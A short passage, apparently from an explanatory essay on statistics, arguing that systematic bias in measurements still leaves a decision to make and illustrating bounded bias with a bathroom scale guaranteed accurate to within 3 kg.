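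Stopping also doesn't remove the need to act. A household that distrusts its test strips still has to decide whether to drink the water. Zhang and Li describe their scenario as a worst case, and in practice a scientist may know something about how large a bias could be. If a manufacturer guarantees that a bathroom scale is accurate to within 3 kg, and 100 weighings average 72 kg, the owner could report a weight between about 69 and 75 kg, which includes the true 70 kg. More weighings would hardly narrow this range, and the guarantee itself would need evidence from outside the scale.
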